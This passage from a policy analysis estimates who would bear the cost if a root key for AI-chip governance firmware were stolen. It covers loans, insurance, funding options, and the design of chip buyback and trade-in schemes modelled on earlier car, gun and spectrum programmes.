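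An export fee may not be legal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exported goods because it did not fairly match the services that exporters received. A fee that covered the cost of inspecting exported chips might survive, but one that raised $14 billion for owners, many of them American, probably would not. In 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell certain chips to China on condition that it give the government a share of the revenue, first 15% and later 25%, and lawyers questioned that arrangement on the same grounds. The ban could also mean that a general charge on chip sales applied only to chips sold within the United States. If those were half the total, the rate would have to double to 6.5%.

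The Huawei program was eventually funded by a Treasury loan and an auction of radio-frequency licences. The FCC held the auction in June 2026 and received $3.572 billion in winning bids, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*. The FCC (2026) announced on 4 September that it had repaid the whole loan, about 18 months after taking it out. Covering $14 billion would take nearly four auctions of that size, and the government has no comparable asset connected with AI chips to sell. But it could borrow the money, pay owners as they surrendered their chips, and repay the loan from a charge on new ones. A 1% charge on all of Nvidia's data-center sales would repay $14 billion in a little over three years, before interest, and add about $350 to the price of a GPU.

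## Owners, lenders and insurers, and paying into a fund beforehand

In the base case, owners lose about $14 billion if neither the chipmaker nor a government compensates them. Some would easily absorb their share. Others bought their chips with loans secured by the chips themselves, and could go bankrupt, leaving their lenders with part of the loss.

Tom's Hardware puts hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-center revenue at 56% for the October 2026 quarter. If they owned the same share of the compromised chips, they would lose about $7.8 billion. In August, Nvidia expected the five largest hyperscalers' capital investments to be nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, they would invest $7.8 billion in less than four days.

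The other $6.2 billion falls on neoclouds, AI developers and other companies, many of which depend on loans. Lenders typically advance 70–80% of the hardware's cost, as Nishball and colleagues explain, and usually require a hyperscaler or similarly creditworthy company to commit first to renting the chips, most often for five years. The neocloud CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on a loan that Meta's commitment supported, but its unsecured bonds yield about 10%.

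### One loan through a forced surrender

Suppose a neocloud buys 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in 139 racks for $556 million. It borrows 75% of that, or $417 million, at 5.9% over five years, so it owes $99 million a year. Lenders want a borrower's annual cash after operating costs to be at least 1.3 times its loan payments, which is $128 million here. Suppose also that the neocloud would just meet that test by renting out each GPU for $2.36 an hour, the average price in Nishball and colleagues' example of an Nvidia guarantee.

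A year later, someone steals the root key, and a regulator orders owners to surrender their chips. The neocloud still owes $343 million. Its racks were worth about $463 million the day before, by the simple formula for ageing chips. Now nobody is allowed to resell the GPUs, and the rest of the equipment might sell for $52 million.

The rent stops next. Customers with "take-or-pay" contracts have to pay for capacity whether they use it or not, but a neocloud that has switched off its chips has no capacity to offer. How much income it loses depends on the replacement schedule:

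| Time each chip is idle | Cash for the year's loan payments at $2.36 an hour | The same at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $128 million (1.3 times the payments) | $272 million (2.8 times) |
| 1 month, replacing in batches | $114 million (1.2 times) | $245 million (2.5 times) |
| 7 months, shutting down first | $26 million (0.3 times) | $86 million (0.9 times) |

Loan agreements generally require the borrower to keep the collateral in good order and its cash above a set multiple of the loan payments. A neocloud that surrenders its accelerators breaks the first requirement and could break the second. The lender may then demand immediate repayment of the whole debt, and the neocloud's other lenders often have the right to do the same.

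The lender would gain little by taking over the business. Mint's *Why Wall Street and Nvidia are building an exotic money pipeline* reports that the people behind Nvidia's new plan for chip-backed debt expect another customer to step in quickly if one defaults. That works when one company fails and its chips are still usable. After a key theft, no customer can take over the chips, and every lender with the same collateral has the same problem.

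A lender might do better by lending the neocloud more money to replace the GPUs. New GPUs for the 139 racks cost $347 million. If the lender financed all of them and spread the combined debt of $690 million over another five years, the payments would rise to $163 million a year. At $4 an hour, the neocloud would have 1.7 times that amount, so the lender should be willing. At $2.36, it could not make the payments. If the lender insisted on its usual limit of 75% of the hardware's value, the neocloud would have to find about $300 million itself, more than twice what it originally invested.

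Many neoclouds could therefore probably survive the theft of a governance key while computing is scarce, if the regulator let them replace their chips in batches. The same replacement order could bankrupt them in a slump.

### How Nvidia could lose money without being liable

Nvidia has promised to support many neoclouds, partly to reduce its dependence on hyperscalers. It guarantees to rent the GPUs that their customers don't want. The Information reports that this guarantee is part of a program some Nvidia staff call the AI Compute Partnership. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the neocloud's revenue. In Nishball and colleagues' example, the guaranteed price is $3.68 an hour in the first year and the market rent is $6.75. The neocloud keeps the first $3.68, and Nvidia takes 40% of the remaining $3.07, or $1.23.

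The guarantee protects a neocloud that lacks customers. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company's credit backstops activate only if partners can build and deliver the infrastructure. A neocloud whose chips are off would therefore probably get nothing from it, unless it had negotiated better terms.

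Nvidia would still lose its share of the revenue, about $9 million a month for every 10,000 idle chips in the example. If customers had left by the time the new chips were running, Nvidia might have to rent the chips itself, at about $207 million a year for 10,000. If a neocloud defaulted, Nvidia would also have to cover the data-center leases it has guaranteed for that company. According to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, Nvidia has also signed leases of about 15 years that it expects to pass on to other companies. Bankrupt neoclouds could not take over those leases.

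A much larger financing plan could add to Nvidia's losses. On 10 August 2026, Nvidia and six financial firms (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR) announced that they would raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The announcement published by Apollo (2026) describes memorandums of understanding, with final agreements still to come. Nvidia has since explained that several separate platforms are meant to raise the money from outside investors over time. Mint noted that none of it had been raised when the plan was announced.

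*AI chip financing*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a plan in which a finance company would buy chips from Nvidia and lease them to users. The users' rent would repay investors, some of whom would take the first losses in return for higher interest. Pinsent Masons says Nvidia has guaranteed that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value. Nvidia says, more cautiously, that it "may" support the chips' residual value for up to 25% of an "opportunity", and that it will decide project by project.

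Either version could expose Nvidia to losses from a key theft, because a chip that nobody may resell has no residual value. Suppose these platforms financed 100,000 of the chips in the base case, at a cost of $5.6 billion. Nvidia might owe up to $1.4 billion if the contracts treated a forced surrender like any other fall in value. Making 100,000 replacement GPUs would cost it only $0.9–1.0 billion, so it could save money by giving them to those owners for free, unless it could have sold them elsewhere at full price.

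The guarantee would not protect the companies using the chips. Pinsent Masons warns that they should not assume they have a direct claim under it, because Nvidia makes the promise to the financiers. The finance company also owns the chips, so it would normally receive any government compensation. Many equipment leases require rent even when the equipment stops working, so a user that signed one could still be paying for chips it no longer had.

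### How much the owners should bear

A GPU rented at $4 an hour brings in about $35,000 a year, roughly its purchase price. Owners therefore make large profits from chips whose risks fall partly on the public. They can also prepare for having to retire chips early by saving some of the rent, buying from more than one chipmaker or choosing chips from batches with different keys. Owners who expect full compensation have little reason to do any of this.

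Owners don't control the root key, so making them pay does little to prevent its theft, except by encouraging them to demand better protection when they buy. A hyperscaler can make that demand, but a small neocloud mostly has to accept what sellers offer, and may not know how many other chips share a key with its own.

A deductible would be a reasonable compromise. Owners could bear the loss of output while they replace chips in batches, and somebody else would pay for the hardware. The lost output is worth $1.3–2.5 billion in the base case, and owners partly control it, so they would have a reason to install the new chips quickly.

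### What existing insurance would cover

Lenders usually require property insurance, but it may not cover replacing chips after a key is compromised. The standard American commercial form, written by the Insurance Services Office, covers "direct physical loss of or damage to" property, and a compromised chip is physically unchanged. In *Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that computers had suffered physical damage when a power cut erased their programming, so an owner could argue that loss of security is also physical damage. That argument has become harder to win since the COVID-19 pandemic, when most American courts decided that an order to close a business was not a physical loss.

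Even if the owner won that point, the form excludes "seizure or destruction of property by order of governmental authority", except when property is destroyed to stop a fire from spreading. The form also excludes losses from laws that regulate the use of property. Cover for lost income normally requires the same kind of physical damage, so it would not pay either.

Cyber insurance comes closer, but most of it covers attacks on the policyholder's own systems, or sometimes on those of a supplier it depends on. Some policies include "bricking" cover, which pays to replace devices that an attack has made useless. A stolen root key leaves the accelerator working, however, and it becomes useless only because of the regulator's order. Many cyber policies also exclude government seizures. If a foreign state stole the key, a further exclusion might apply, because since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required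 its cyber insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or ability to function.

Product-recall insurance protects the manufacturer, so an owner would benefit only indirectly. A manufacturer's ordinary liability policy usually excludes the cost of withdrawing products because of a "known or suspected defect, deficiency, inadequacy or dangerous condition". Separate recall policies cover that cost, but generally only if the product has injured people or damaged property, or is likely to, and a chip whose key has been stolen does neither directly.

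Large companies can negotiate their own wording, and an insurer could write a policy for key theft, but the policy would need a great deal of money behind it. The reinsurer Munich Re estimated that cyber insurance premiums worldwide totaled about $16 billion in 2025, hardly more than the loss in the base case.

### The fair premium and the cost of capital

An insurance premium is fair if it equals the average loss:

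fair premium = *p* × *R*

- *p* is the chance of a compromise in one year.
- *R* is the cost of replacing one chip.

At $4 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, *R* is about $55,600. With a 1% yearly chance of compromise, the fair yearly premium is $556 per chip, or $278 million for all 500,000. The 1% is an assumption, because no record of such thefts exists to estimate it from. A policy that paid only the remaining value of ageing chips would cost half as much over six years.

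For ordinary failures, an insurer could charge little more than this. If each of 500,000 chips had an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, about 5,000 would fail in a typical year, and the number would almost never exceed 5,200. The insurer would need about $290 million to pay for the failed chips, and nearly all of it would come from that year's premiums.

Chips that share a root key don't fail independently. The uncertainty in the average loss per chip, measured by its standard deviation, is

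*σ* = *R* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*))

where *N* is the number of insured chips and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. With independent failures, *ρ* is 0 and *σ* is about $8. With one shared key, *ρ* is 1 and *σ* is about $5,500, however many chips the insurer adds. In 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other it owes $27.8 billion. Premiums of $278 million a year would take a century to add up to that.

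The insurer therefore has to have almost the whole sum available from the first day. Its investors will want compensation for risking that money. If they require an extra 5% a year, the premium looks like this:

| Yearly chance of compromise | Fair premium per chip | Premium including capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $56 | $2,830 |
| 1% | $556 | $3,310 |
| 5% | $2,780 | $5,420 |

Better security lowers the full premium only slightly. If a chipmaker cut the chance of a theft from 1% to 0.1%, the premium would fall by only 15%, because the insurer would still need nearly the same capital.

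Dividing the fleet among more keys helps much more. Suppose there are ten keys, each covering 50,000 chips, and that stealing one doesn't make the others easier to steal. Capital of $5.6 billion would then cover two thefts in the same year, and three or more would happen about once in 9,000 years. The premium would fall to about $1,080.

Real insurers could charge less than the table suggests, since the same capital can also back policies against hurricanes and earthquakes. But they would have to watch their holdings of chip-backed debt, which Pinsent Masons expects insurance companies to buy. If a key were compromised, an insurer that had covered the chips and also held the debt would lose money on both.

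### Four ways to have the money ready

A government could arrange the money in advance through a levy on new chips, a bond from the chipmaker, a catastrophe bond or an industry-wide promise to pay after a loss. The table compares these options for a $14 billion loss. The comparison assumes that a bank or insurer charges 1–2% a year to guarantee the chipmaker's payment, and that investors in the catastrophe bond want 6%, of which 1% covers the expected loss and 5% is a return for taking the risk.

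| Method | Yearly cost before a theft | Available if the theft comes within a year | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% levy on Nvidia's data-center sales | $4.3 billion until the fund is full | At most $4.3 billion | Buyers of new chips |
| Bond posted by the chipmaker | $140–280 million | $14 billion | The chipmaker |
| Catastrophe bond | $840 million | $14 billion | Investors |
| Charge on the industry afterwards | Almost nothing | Little at first | Companies with unaffected chips |

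A fund built from a levy on the industry could start paying owners before it was full if the Treasury agreed to lend the difference. American deposit insurance works this way, with banks paying fees into a fund and the Treasury providing a $100 billion credit line. But a levy takes money out of the industry for a theft that may never happen, and Congress might spend the money on something else.

**A chipmaker's bond** puts the cost on the company that usually guards the key. A bank or insurer promises to pay if the chipmaker can't, then recovers what it can from the chipmaker. American coal companies must post similar bonds to pay for restoring mined land. Some states let large coal companies rely on their own promise to pay instead, but several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, and a chipmaker's own promise would be just as unreliable.

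The regulator could set the bond at the largest loss that compromising any one of the chipmaker's keys would cause. Splitting the fleet evenly across ten keys would then cut the bond from $14 billion to $1.4 billion, giving the chipmaker a stronger incentive to divide its fleet than ordinary insurance pricing does. Smaller chipmakers, which might otherwise be shut out of the market, could also afford the bond.

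**A catastrophe bond** raises money from investors, who deposit it in a trust and lose it if a specified disaster happens. The London insurer Beazley had about $500 million of cyber cover from such bonds by the end of 2024. The whole catastrophe bond market was then about $50 billion, so a $14 billion bond for a single key would be hard to sell. The theft of a key is also harder to verify than a hurricane, because copying a key leaves the original in place. The bond would therefore have to name an official body whose finding of a theft counts as proof.

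**Charging the industry afterwards** has a precedent in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers the public's claims after an American nuclear accident. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If claims exceed that, every reactor operator owes up to about $158 million per reactor, payable at no more than about $25 million a year, whoever caused the accident. With around 95 reactors, this comes to roughly $15 billion. Operators have never had to make these payments. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, private insurers paid about $71 million in claims.

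The Act does not pay for the operator's own damaged reactor. Nuclear companies insure their plants through a mutual company that they own, which can also demand extra money from its members after a large loss. This kind of mutual insurance is closer to what chip owners would need.

For chips, the charge would have to fall on accelerators whose keys were still safe. If the world's stock reaches 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, as Epoch AI's forecast implies, raising $14 billion would take about $600–900 per unaffected Blackwell GPU, or $100–150 a year over six years. Collecting the money from the chipmakers would be simplest, and they would then want to inspect each other's key storage. Reactor operators similarly set up an institute to inspect each other's plants after Three Mile Island.

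This method fails when one key covers too much of the market. If the key covered everything Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, the charge would rise to about $8,000–15,000 per unaffected Blackwell GPU, and many of the companies paying it would also be replacing their own older chips.

A bond and a later charge would each be smaller if they were combined. Nvidia could make the replacement GPUs in the base case for $4.3–4.9 billion, so a $5 billion bond would cover the production cost as long as Nvidia stayed in business. If Nvidia went bankrupt and owners had to buy elsewhere at market prices, a charge on the industry could raise the remaining $9 billion at about $400–600 per unaffected Blackwell GPU.

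## How a buyback or trade-in scheme would work

A buyback pays owners cash for the compromised chips they surrender, while a trade-in gives them a new chip or credit towards one. Whoever provides the money, either scheme has to collect the chips and make sure that each payment takes a real one out of use. No government seems to have tried either with accelerators, but several have used similar schemes for cars, guns and radio frequencies.

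### What earlier schemes achieved

The closest parallel is Volkswagen's diesel buyback. In 2015 the company admitted that secret software in its American diesel cars cheated emissions tests. Like the owner of a compromised accelerator, the drivers had little reason to give up their cars, because the cars still drove well and the pollution harmed other people. In a 2016 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other agencies, Volkswagen agreed to buy the cars back, and to pay more into a pollution fund if it recalled less than 85% of the affected 2.0-litre cars.

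Australia banned semi-automatic rifles and several kinds of shotgun after a mass shooting in 1996. New Zealand banned many semi-automatic firearms in 2019, after a gunman attacked two mosques. Both governments paid people for guns they had bought legally. Australia paid market value, according to *The main reforms*, a book chapter on the 1996 laws. State auditors later examined the results in the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) and the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020).

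In 2020 the FCC wanted satellite companies to vacate part of the C-band, a range of frequencies that carried television programs, so that mobile networks could use it for 5G. The companies had until December 2025 to leave, but the agency offered $9.7 billion to those that left two years early. The FCC's *Order Denying Stay Petition* (2020) explains that this payment rewarded speed and did not depend on costs. The buyers of the frequencies also had to reimburse the cost of moving, which SpaceNews put at up to $5.2 billion.

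The fifth scheme is the American car trade-in of 2009, known as Cash for Clunkers. It gave people credit towards a new car if they scrapped an inefficient one, mainly to revive car sales in a recession.

| Scheme | Price rule | Deadline | Participation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen diesels | Retail value just before the scandal | Claims by September 2018 | Payments on over 88% of the cars | Expensive, at over $9.5 billion |
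| US car trade-in | Credit of $3,500 or $4,500 | August 2009, when the money had nearly run out | About 680,000 cars | Mostly moved purchases forward |
| Australian guns | Market value | 12 months | About 640,000 guns | Paid for items outside the law |
| New Zealand guns | 95%, 70% or 25% of a list price, by condition | 6 months | 61,332 guns | Nobody knew how many guns existed |
| Satellite spectrum | A fixed sum for each company | December 2021 and December 2023 | All five eligible companies | Disputes over who deserved what |

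Volkswagen's offer was generous and it worked. The *Federal Trade Commission’s Final Status Report on Consumer Compensation* (2020) implies an average of about $20,000 for each car on which the company paid. The report's 88% figure can't be compared directly with the 85% target because it counts payments instead of recalls and includes cars with larger engines. Among owners who completed a claim and could choose between giving up the car and keeping it with a repair, 86.2% gave it up. Bosch, which supplied parts for the diesels, contributed more than $300 million, according to Carrier Management (2020).

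The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi found that the car trade-in caused about 370,000 extra purchases in the summer of 2009, and that lower sales over the next seven months cancelled out nearly all of them. That made it a poor way to revive the car industry, but bringing replacements forward would be useful in a chip recall, because retiring a compromised chip seven months early gives seven months of extra safety. The greater concern for a recall is paying owners who would have replaced their chips anyway. Nearly half of the 680,000 buyers in the car scheme would apparently have bought a car that summer without the payment.

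Via Satellite's *Intelsat and SES Complete C-Band Spectrum Clearing* (2023) reports that the two largest satellite companies had finished by August 2023, almost four months before their deadline. The auction of the frequencies raised $80.9 billion, so the rewards took only 12% of the proceeds. A chip recall would have no comparable proceeds to fund rewards.

The FCC's offer would take effect only if companies entitled to at least 80% of the reward agreed to it. Intelsat's share was 50% and SES's was 41%, so either could have blocked it. A similar threshold in a chip recall would give the hyperscalers a veto. Letting each owner join separately would be safer.

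### From the list of chips to the payment

The regulator first has to define which chips are eligible, most clearly by the compromised fingerprint, backed by a list of the products and production batches that carry it. With a looser definition, the scheme could pay for items it was not meant to cover, as happened in Australia's gun buyback. Officials told the states that the federal government would also reimburse them for weapons that had been illegal before 1996, although the law did not allow it. The states spent at least A$7.5 million on items outside the law, including A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon, and people handed in large quantities of spare parts. For chips, the equivalents would be failed GPUs from repair shops, loose boards and engineering samples. In New Zealand, valuers also had to watch for guns whose parts were worth more separately than together, and the same could be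 true of a rack's GPUs, processors and switches.

An incomplete price list causes delay. The list for New Zealand's gun buyback grew from 314 to 454 models in four months, and the police had to go back and raise some payments.

Next, the regulator matches each chip's serial number to a register of owners. In its gun buyback, New Zealand had reliable enough records for only one class of weapon, military-style semi-automatics, and the police accounted for 95% of the 15,037 on record. Owners had handed in about two-thirds, and most of the rest were awaiting a decision. Estimates of the total number of banned guns ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the 61,332 that owners handed in or had modified could be a quarter of the total or nearly all of it. Without a register, a chip regulator might be similarly unsure what share of the chips it had recovered.

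Nvidia presumably knows the serial numbers of the chips it shipped, but many of those chips went to server makers that sold them on. Fleet Intelligence covers little more than 100,000 GPUs. A register can also become inaccurate over time. A check of New Zealand's paper gun register, which the country later abandoned, found errors in 66% of the entries.

A refundable deposit could keep a chip register current. Suppose buyers paid 5% of the price, or $1,750 per GPU, and the registered owner got it back in instalments over five years. Anyone who bought a used chip would then want the register to show the sale, and unclaimed deposits would point inspectors to missing chips. The register would need strong protection because it would show where the world's most valuable computers are. During New Zealand's gun buyback, an unauthorized change by a contractor exposed the records of 436 owners to another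 user.

Setting a price takes longer if different owners get different rates. New Zealand paid dealers the wholesale cost of their stock and private owners closer to the retail price. This gave dealers a reason to pass off stock as personal property, and the first controls against this failed. A chip scheme that paid less for unsold stock than for installed GPUs would tempt resellers to install their stock quickly.

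The owner then reserves a replacement. The factory queue is the main cause of delay at this step, but owners could also abuse the system by reserving new chips for old ones that no longer work, or by selling their places in the queue. To prevent this, the regulator could tie each place to a registered serial number and charge full price for the new chip if the old one does not arrive within, say, a month.

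Collecting chips is easier than collecting guns because they are in far fewer places, though each place holds more of them. To process all the GPUs in the base case within six months, inspectors would have to handle about 39 racks, or 2,800 GPUs, every day. If there were too few inspectors, owners would have to wait. When the Australian state of New South Wales opened another gun buyback in November 2026, owners quickly booked every appointment at the six participating police stations, according to UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales*.

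Inspectors would have to start each chip on their own equipment with firmware they had loaded themselves, because forged firmware could report any serial number. They would then compare the number in the silicon with the register and run a short speed test. Otherwise an owner could hand in broken or cheaper GPUs under the serial numbers of good ones.

Chips that can't be refitted would then be destroyed. In New Zealand's gun buyback, police crushed each gun in three places at the collection site, shredded it elsewhere, and checked the records against the crates. They kept disputed guns intact until the dispute was resolved. For accelerators, an inspector could drill through each GPU before it left the building and seal disputed ones in storage so that nobody could run them during a dispute over price.

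If a technician can refit the chip by replacing a separate part, the change has to be permanent, as New Zealand required for weapons modified under its gun buyback. Otherwise, the owner could put the old part back. New Zealand paid up to NZ$300 per weapon for approved gunsmiths to make the modifications, but it took until halfway through the scheme to approve them. A chip regulator should approve technicians before the scheme opens.

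Payment would be the last step. The satellite companies received their rewards only after they had cleared the frequencies. The new licence holders then had 60 days to pay a clearinghouse, which had seven days to pass the money on. A neocloud with monthly loan payments would need the same certainty about when it would be paid. The regulator could place the money with a bank before collection and release it when the inspector reports that the chip is destroyed. It would also need to decide beforehand whether the money goes to the chip's user, its lender or a leasing company, because otherwise two of them might claim it.

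Administering the scheme should cost little compared with the chips. New Zealand expected to spend NZ$18 million administering its gun buyback and later estimated NZ$35 million, or about NZ$570 per gun. Even at that rate, administration would cost only about 1% of a GPU's price.

### Four ways to set the price

A regulator could pay what the owner originally paid, what the chip would have sold for before the theft, the original price less depreciation, or the cost of a replacement. These rules differ little for a new chip but greatly for an old one:

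| Pricing rule | One-year-old Blackwell Ultra GPU | Four-year-old H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $35,000 | $25,000 |
| Market value before the theft | Normally under $36,000 | Normally under $14,500 |
| Depreciated value, six-year life | $29,000 | $8,300 |
| Replacement of equal capacity | $31,000–36,000 | $12,500–14,500 |
| One place in a Vera Rubin rack for each old GPU | $108,000 | $108,000 |

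The market values are upper limits when new hardware is easy to buy, because nobody should pay more for a used chip than for the same capacity in a new one. During a shortage, buyers might pay more.

**The purchase price** is easy to check against an invoice, but it favours owners of old chips. The H100's owner would receive three times the chip's depreciated value, despite having already earned four years of income from it. Hyperscalers would get less than neoclouds for the same chip, because they bought at a discount. Related companies could sell chips to each other at inflated prices, so the regulator would have to accept only invoices dated before the theft.

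Paying the **market value before the theft** treats owners of older and newer chips most evenly, and it was the basis of both gun buybacks and Volkswagen's offer. Using a date before the news breaks keeps the theft from lowering the payment. The value is hard to establish when few used GPUs are sold publicly. To value guns, New Zealand hired the accounting firm KPMG, which consulted retailers, auctioneers and records of second-hand sales. Of the gun owners surveyed, 78% thought their payment was fair. Speculators could still buy compromised chips cheaply after the news and hand them in at the old price. For diesels sold after the scandal broke, Volkswagen's settlement split part of the compensation between the seller and the buyer.

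**Depreciated value** costs the payer least and is the basis of the $14 billion in the base case. However, the payment falls to zero on a fixed date, even if the chip still earns money. The owner of a seven-year-old accelerator would get nothing for surrendering it. If the regulator adopted Michael Burry's estimate of a useful life of three years or less, the owner of the four-year-old H100 would also get nothing. A minimum payment for any working chip would solve this at little cost, since most of the fleet is new.

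Paying owners **the cost of replacement** leaves none of them short of computing power, but it gives owners of old chips several extra years of use. Replacing GPUs one for one also gives them a very large upgrade. The FCC avoided paying for upgrades in the C-band by making satellite companies pay for any features they added that the move did not require.

Paying the same amount for every chip would be simpler still, but owners would turn in their less valuable ones. Under Cash for Clunkers, people traded in cars worth less than the credit, since owners of better cars could sell them for more. If a chip scheme paid $15,000 for any accelerator, owners would hand in H100s and keep their Blackwells, which are far more useful to anyone trying to evade a rule.

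Borrowers also need a provision for owing more than their GPUs are worth. Volkswagen offered to pay off car loans that exceeded the car's value, up to 130% of the buyback price. After a year, the neocloud that bought 10,000 GPUs with borrowed money would owe $343 million, while its GPUs would have a depreciated value of $289 million. Volkswagen's rule would allow a payment of up to $376 million, enough to clear the debt. However, the loan also paid for the rest of the racks, which the neocloud might keep, and the $54 million above the GPUs' value would mainly protect a lender that had chosen to take the risk.

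### When an owner would surrender a chip

A fair price may still be too low to persuade an owner who expects to get away with keeping the chip. Surrendering it pays when

*B* + *T* ≥ (1 − *q*)*V* − *qF*

- *B* is the payment for the chip.
- *T* is the value of receiving a replacement ahead of the ordinary queue.
- *V* is the value of keeping the chip, or the lowest price at which the owner would freely sell it.
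- *q* is the chance that the regulator detects the chip and cuts it off.
- *F* is the penalty if that happens.

The left side is what the owner gets by obeying, and the right side is the average result of refusing. An owner who refuses keeps the chip's value with probability 1 − *q* and otherwise loses it and pays the penalty.

A one-year-old Blackwell Ultra GPU, for example, has a depreciated value of $29,000. An owner who sold it and waited three months for a new one would lose output worth about $8,000 at the six-year rental rate. The owner would therefore want about $37,000 for it, which is *V*. Priority delivery would remove the wait, so *T* is $8,000. With a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of $35,000, refusing is worth 0.9 × $37,000 − 0.1 × $35,000, or $29,800. A payment of $21,800 plus priority delivery would match that.

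The lowest sufficient payment for other values is:

| Chance of detection | No penalty | Penalty of $35,000 | Penalty of $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $29,000 | $29,000 | $29,000 |
| 10% | $25,300 | $21,800 | $5,300 |
| 25% | $19,800 | $11,000 | Nothing |
| 50% | $10,500 | Nothing | Nothing |

With the $35,000 penalty, each extra percentage point in the chance of detection lowers the necessary payment by $720 per GPU, or $360 million for the whole fleet. Inspectors could save many times what they cost. By contrast, a fine of $14,000 per hidden rack, the same size as a fine proposed in the Huawei program, would lower the payment by less than $20 per GPU at a 10% chance of detection.

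These figures assume early detection. An owner caught after three years has already had most of the benefit, so the regulator would have to base the penalty on how long the chip had been running.

The chance of detection also varies between owners. The locations of the hyperscalers' largest data centers are well known, and these companies have shareholders, auditors and government contracts, so in theory they would surrender their chips without payment. Payment matters more to a little-known company with a few hundred GPUs in a rented room. But a government could hardly pay only the owners most likely to cheat, so it would spend most of the money on owners who would have complied for less. Harsher penalties for hiding chips would avoid some of that waste.

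### Buyers who want chips without controls

A stolen key may also make compromised chips more valuable to some buyers. If new accelerators check for a licence and old ones can run forged firmware that skips the check, a company that cannot get a licence would pay extra for an old one. It would also need to get the firmware from the thief or from someone the thief had supplied. No published evidence shows how large the premium would be.

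If such a buyer offers $60,000 for the GPU in the example, *V* rises to $60,000, and the payment needed at a 10% chance of detection rises from $21,800 to $42,500. The regulator would then pay more for a compromised GPU than a new one costs. To keep the payment at $21,800, it would have to raise the chance of detection to 32% or the penalty to $242,000.

The premium could grow during the recall because each surrendered chip makes the rest scarcer. New Zealand's police listed growth in illegal trade among the main risks to their buyback. Banning transfers of compromised chips from the day the theft becomes public would help if inspectors check the largest holdings early. The premium would probably matter most in countries where American inspectors have no access.

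### Cash or credit

Trade-in credit has a large advantage during a shortage because it can include an early place in the queue. That place was worth $8,000 in the example and would be worth nearly $15,000 at late November 2026 rents. Offering it costs the government nothing, but another customer waits longer.

If the chipmaker is paying, credit toward a new GPU is also cheaper than a $29,000 cash payment, because a new GPU costs Nvidia only about $9,000–10,000 to make. Credit loses this advantage if Nvidia could have sold that GPU at full price.

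Cash suits owners who are short of money or no longer want as many chips. When Intelsat became entitled to $3.67 billion for clearing its frequencies early, it planned to use half the money to reduce its debt. A struggling neocloud would want to do the same, and credit that it could spend only on new Nvidia hardware would not help it pay a lender. Credit would also tie owners to the company that lost the key. If demand for computing collapsed, the early place in the queue would be worthless and most owners would prefer cash.

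The best offer would therefore let owners choose between cash and a replacement. The owner of a one-year-old GPU could sell it for $29,000, or trade it in and pay about $6,000 for a new one with priority delivery. The $6,000 covers the extra year of service that the new chip provides.

### Flat or falling payments

A payment that stays the same until a deadline gives owners a reason to wait, because they can keep earning money from the old chip in the meantime. In New Zealand's six-month gun buyback, owners handed in more guns towards the end, as they had in Australia's.

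The satellite companies' rewards shrank the later they finished, according to FindLaw's *Accelerated relocation payment*. A company that missed a deadline by up to 30 days lost 5% of its reward. The loss rose to 20% by 90 days, 50% by 150 days, and 100% after 180 days. More than 75% of the money depended on the second deadline, so companies still had a strong incentive to finish on time after meeting the first.

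Whether the same schedule would work for chips depends on how much an owner gains by waiting. An owner who can run only one chip in each position gains about $480 a month by delaying the replacement of a $35,000 GPU. The GPU's depreciated value also falls by about $480 a month, so paying that value on the day of surrender already removes the gain. But an owner with spare power could install the new GPU and keep the old one running beside it, earning $2,600 to $4,900 a month.

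Under the satellite schedule, a $29,000 payment would fall by only $1,450 in each of the first two months. An owner running both chips would earn the most by surrendering the old one two months late at the lower rent, or four months late at the higher rent. To remove the incentive to delay at either rent, the payment would have to fall by about 17% a month from the start, reaching zero after six months. The reductions for each chip should start only once its replacement is working, or owners would lose money because of delays at Nvidia.

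A buyback works better with flat payments than with payments that might rise. New South Wales is offering up to A$1,000 for a gun in the first phase of its buyback and up to A$10,000 for more valuable ones from early 2027, according to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026), which gives owners of valuable guns a reason to wait. The state has also not yet made surrender compulsory for people who own more guns than the new limit allows, and opposition parties have promised to abolish limits. The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026) reports that only two of Australia's eight states and territories had joined when the scheme opened, after the national plan stalled partly over who would pay.

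Chip owners would likewise wait to turn in their chips if they expected Congress to raise the payment or drop the recall. A regulator should therefore publish the whole schedule and secure the funding before it collects the first chip. Penalties should begin as soon as the payment reaches zero, because from then on only *q* and *F* give owners a reason to turn in their chips.

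## Whether owners abroad would comply

Inspections and penalties work best inside the country that orders the recall. American officials can enter a data center in Texas with a warrant and fine its owner. To recover a chip in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen, they need help from the owner, the chipmaker or another government. How much help they get depends largely on who holds the chip.

### Four groups of foreign holders

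Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips but not where the chips are, so any count of those abroad is rough.

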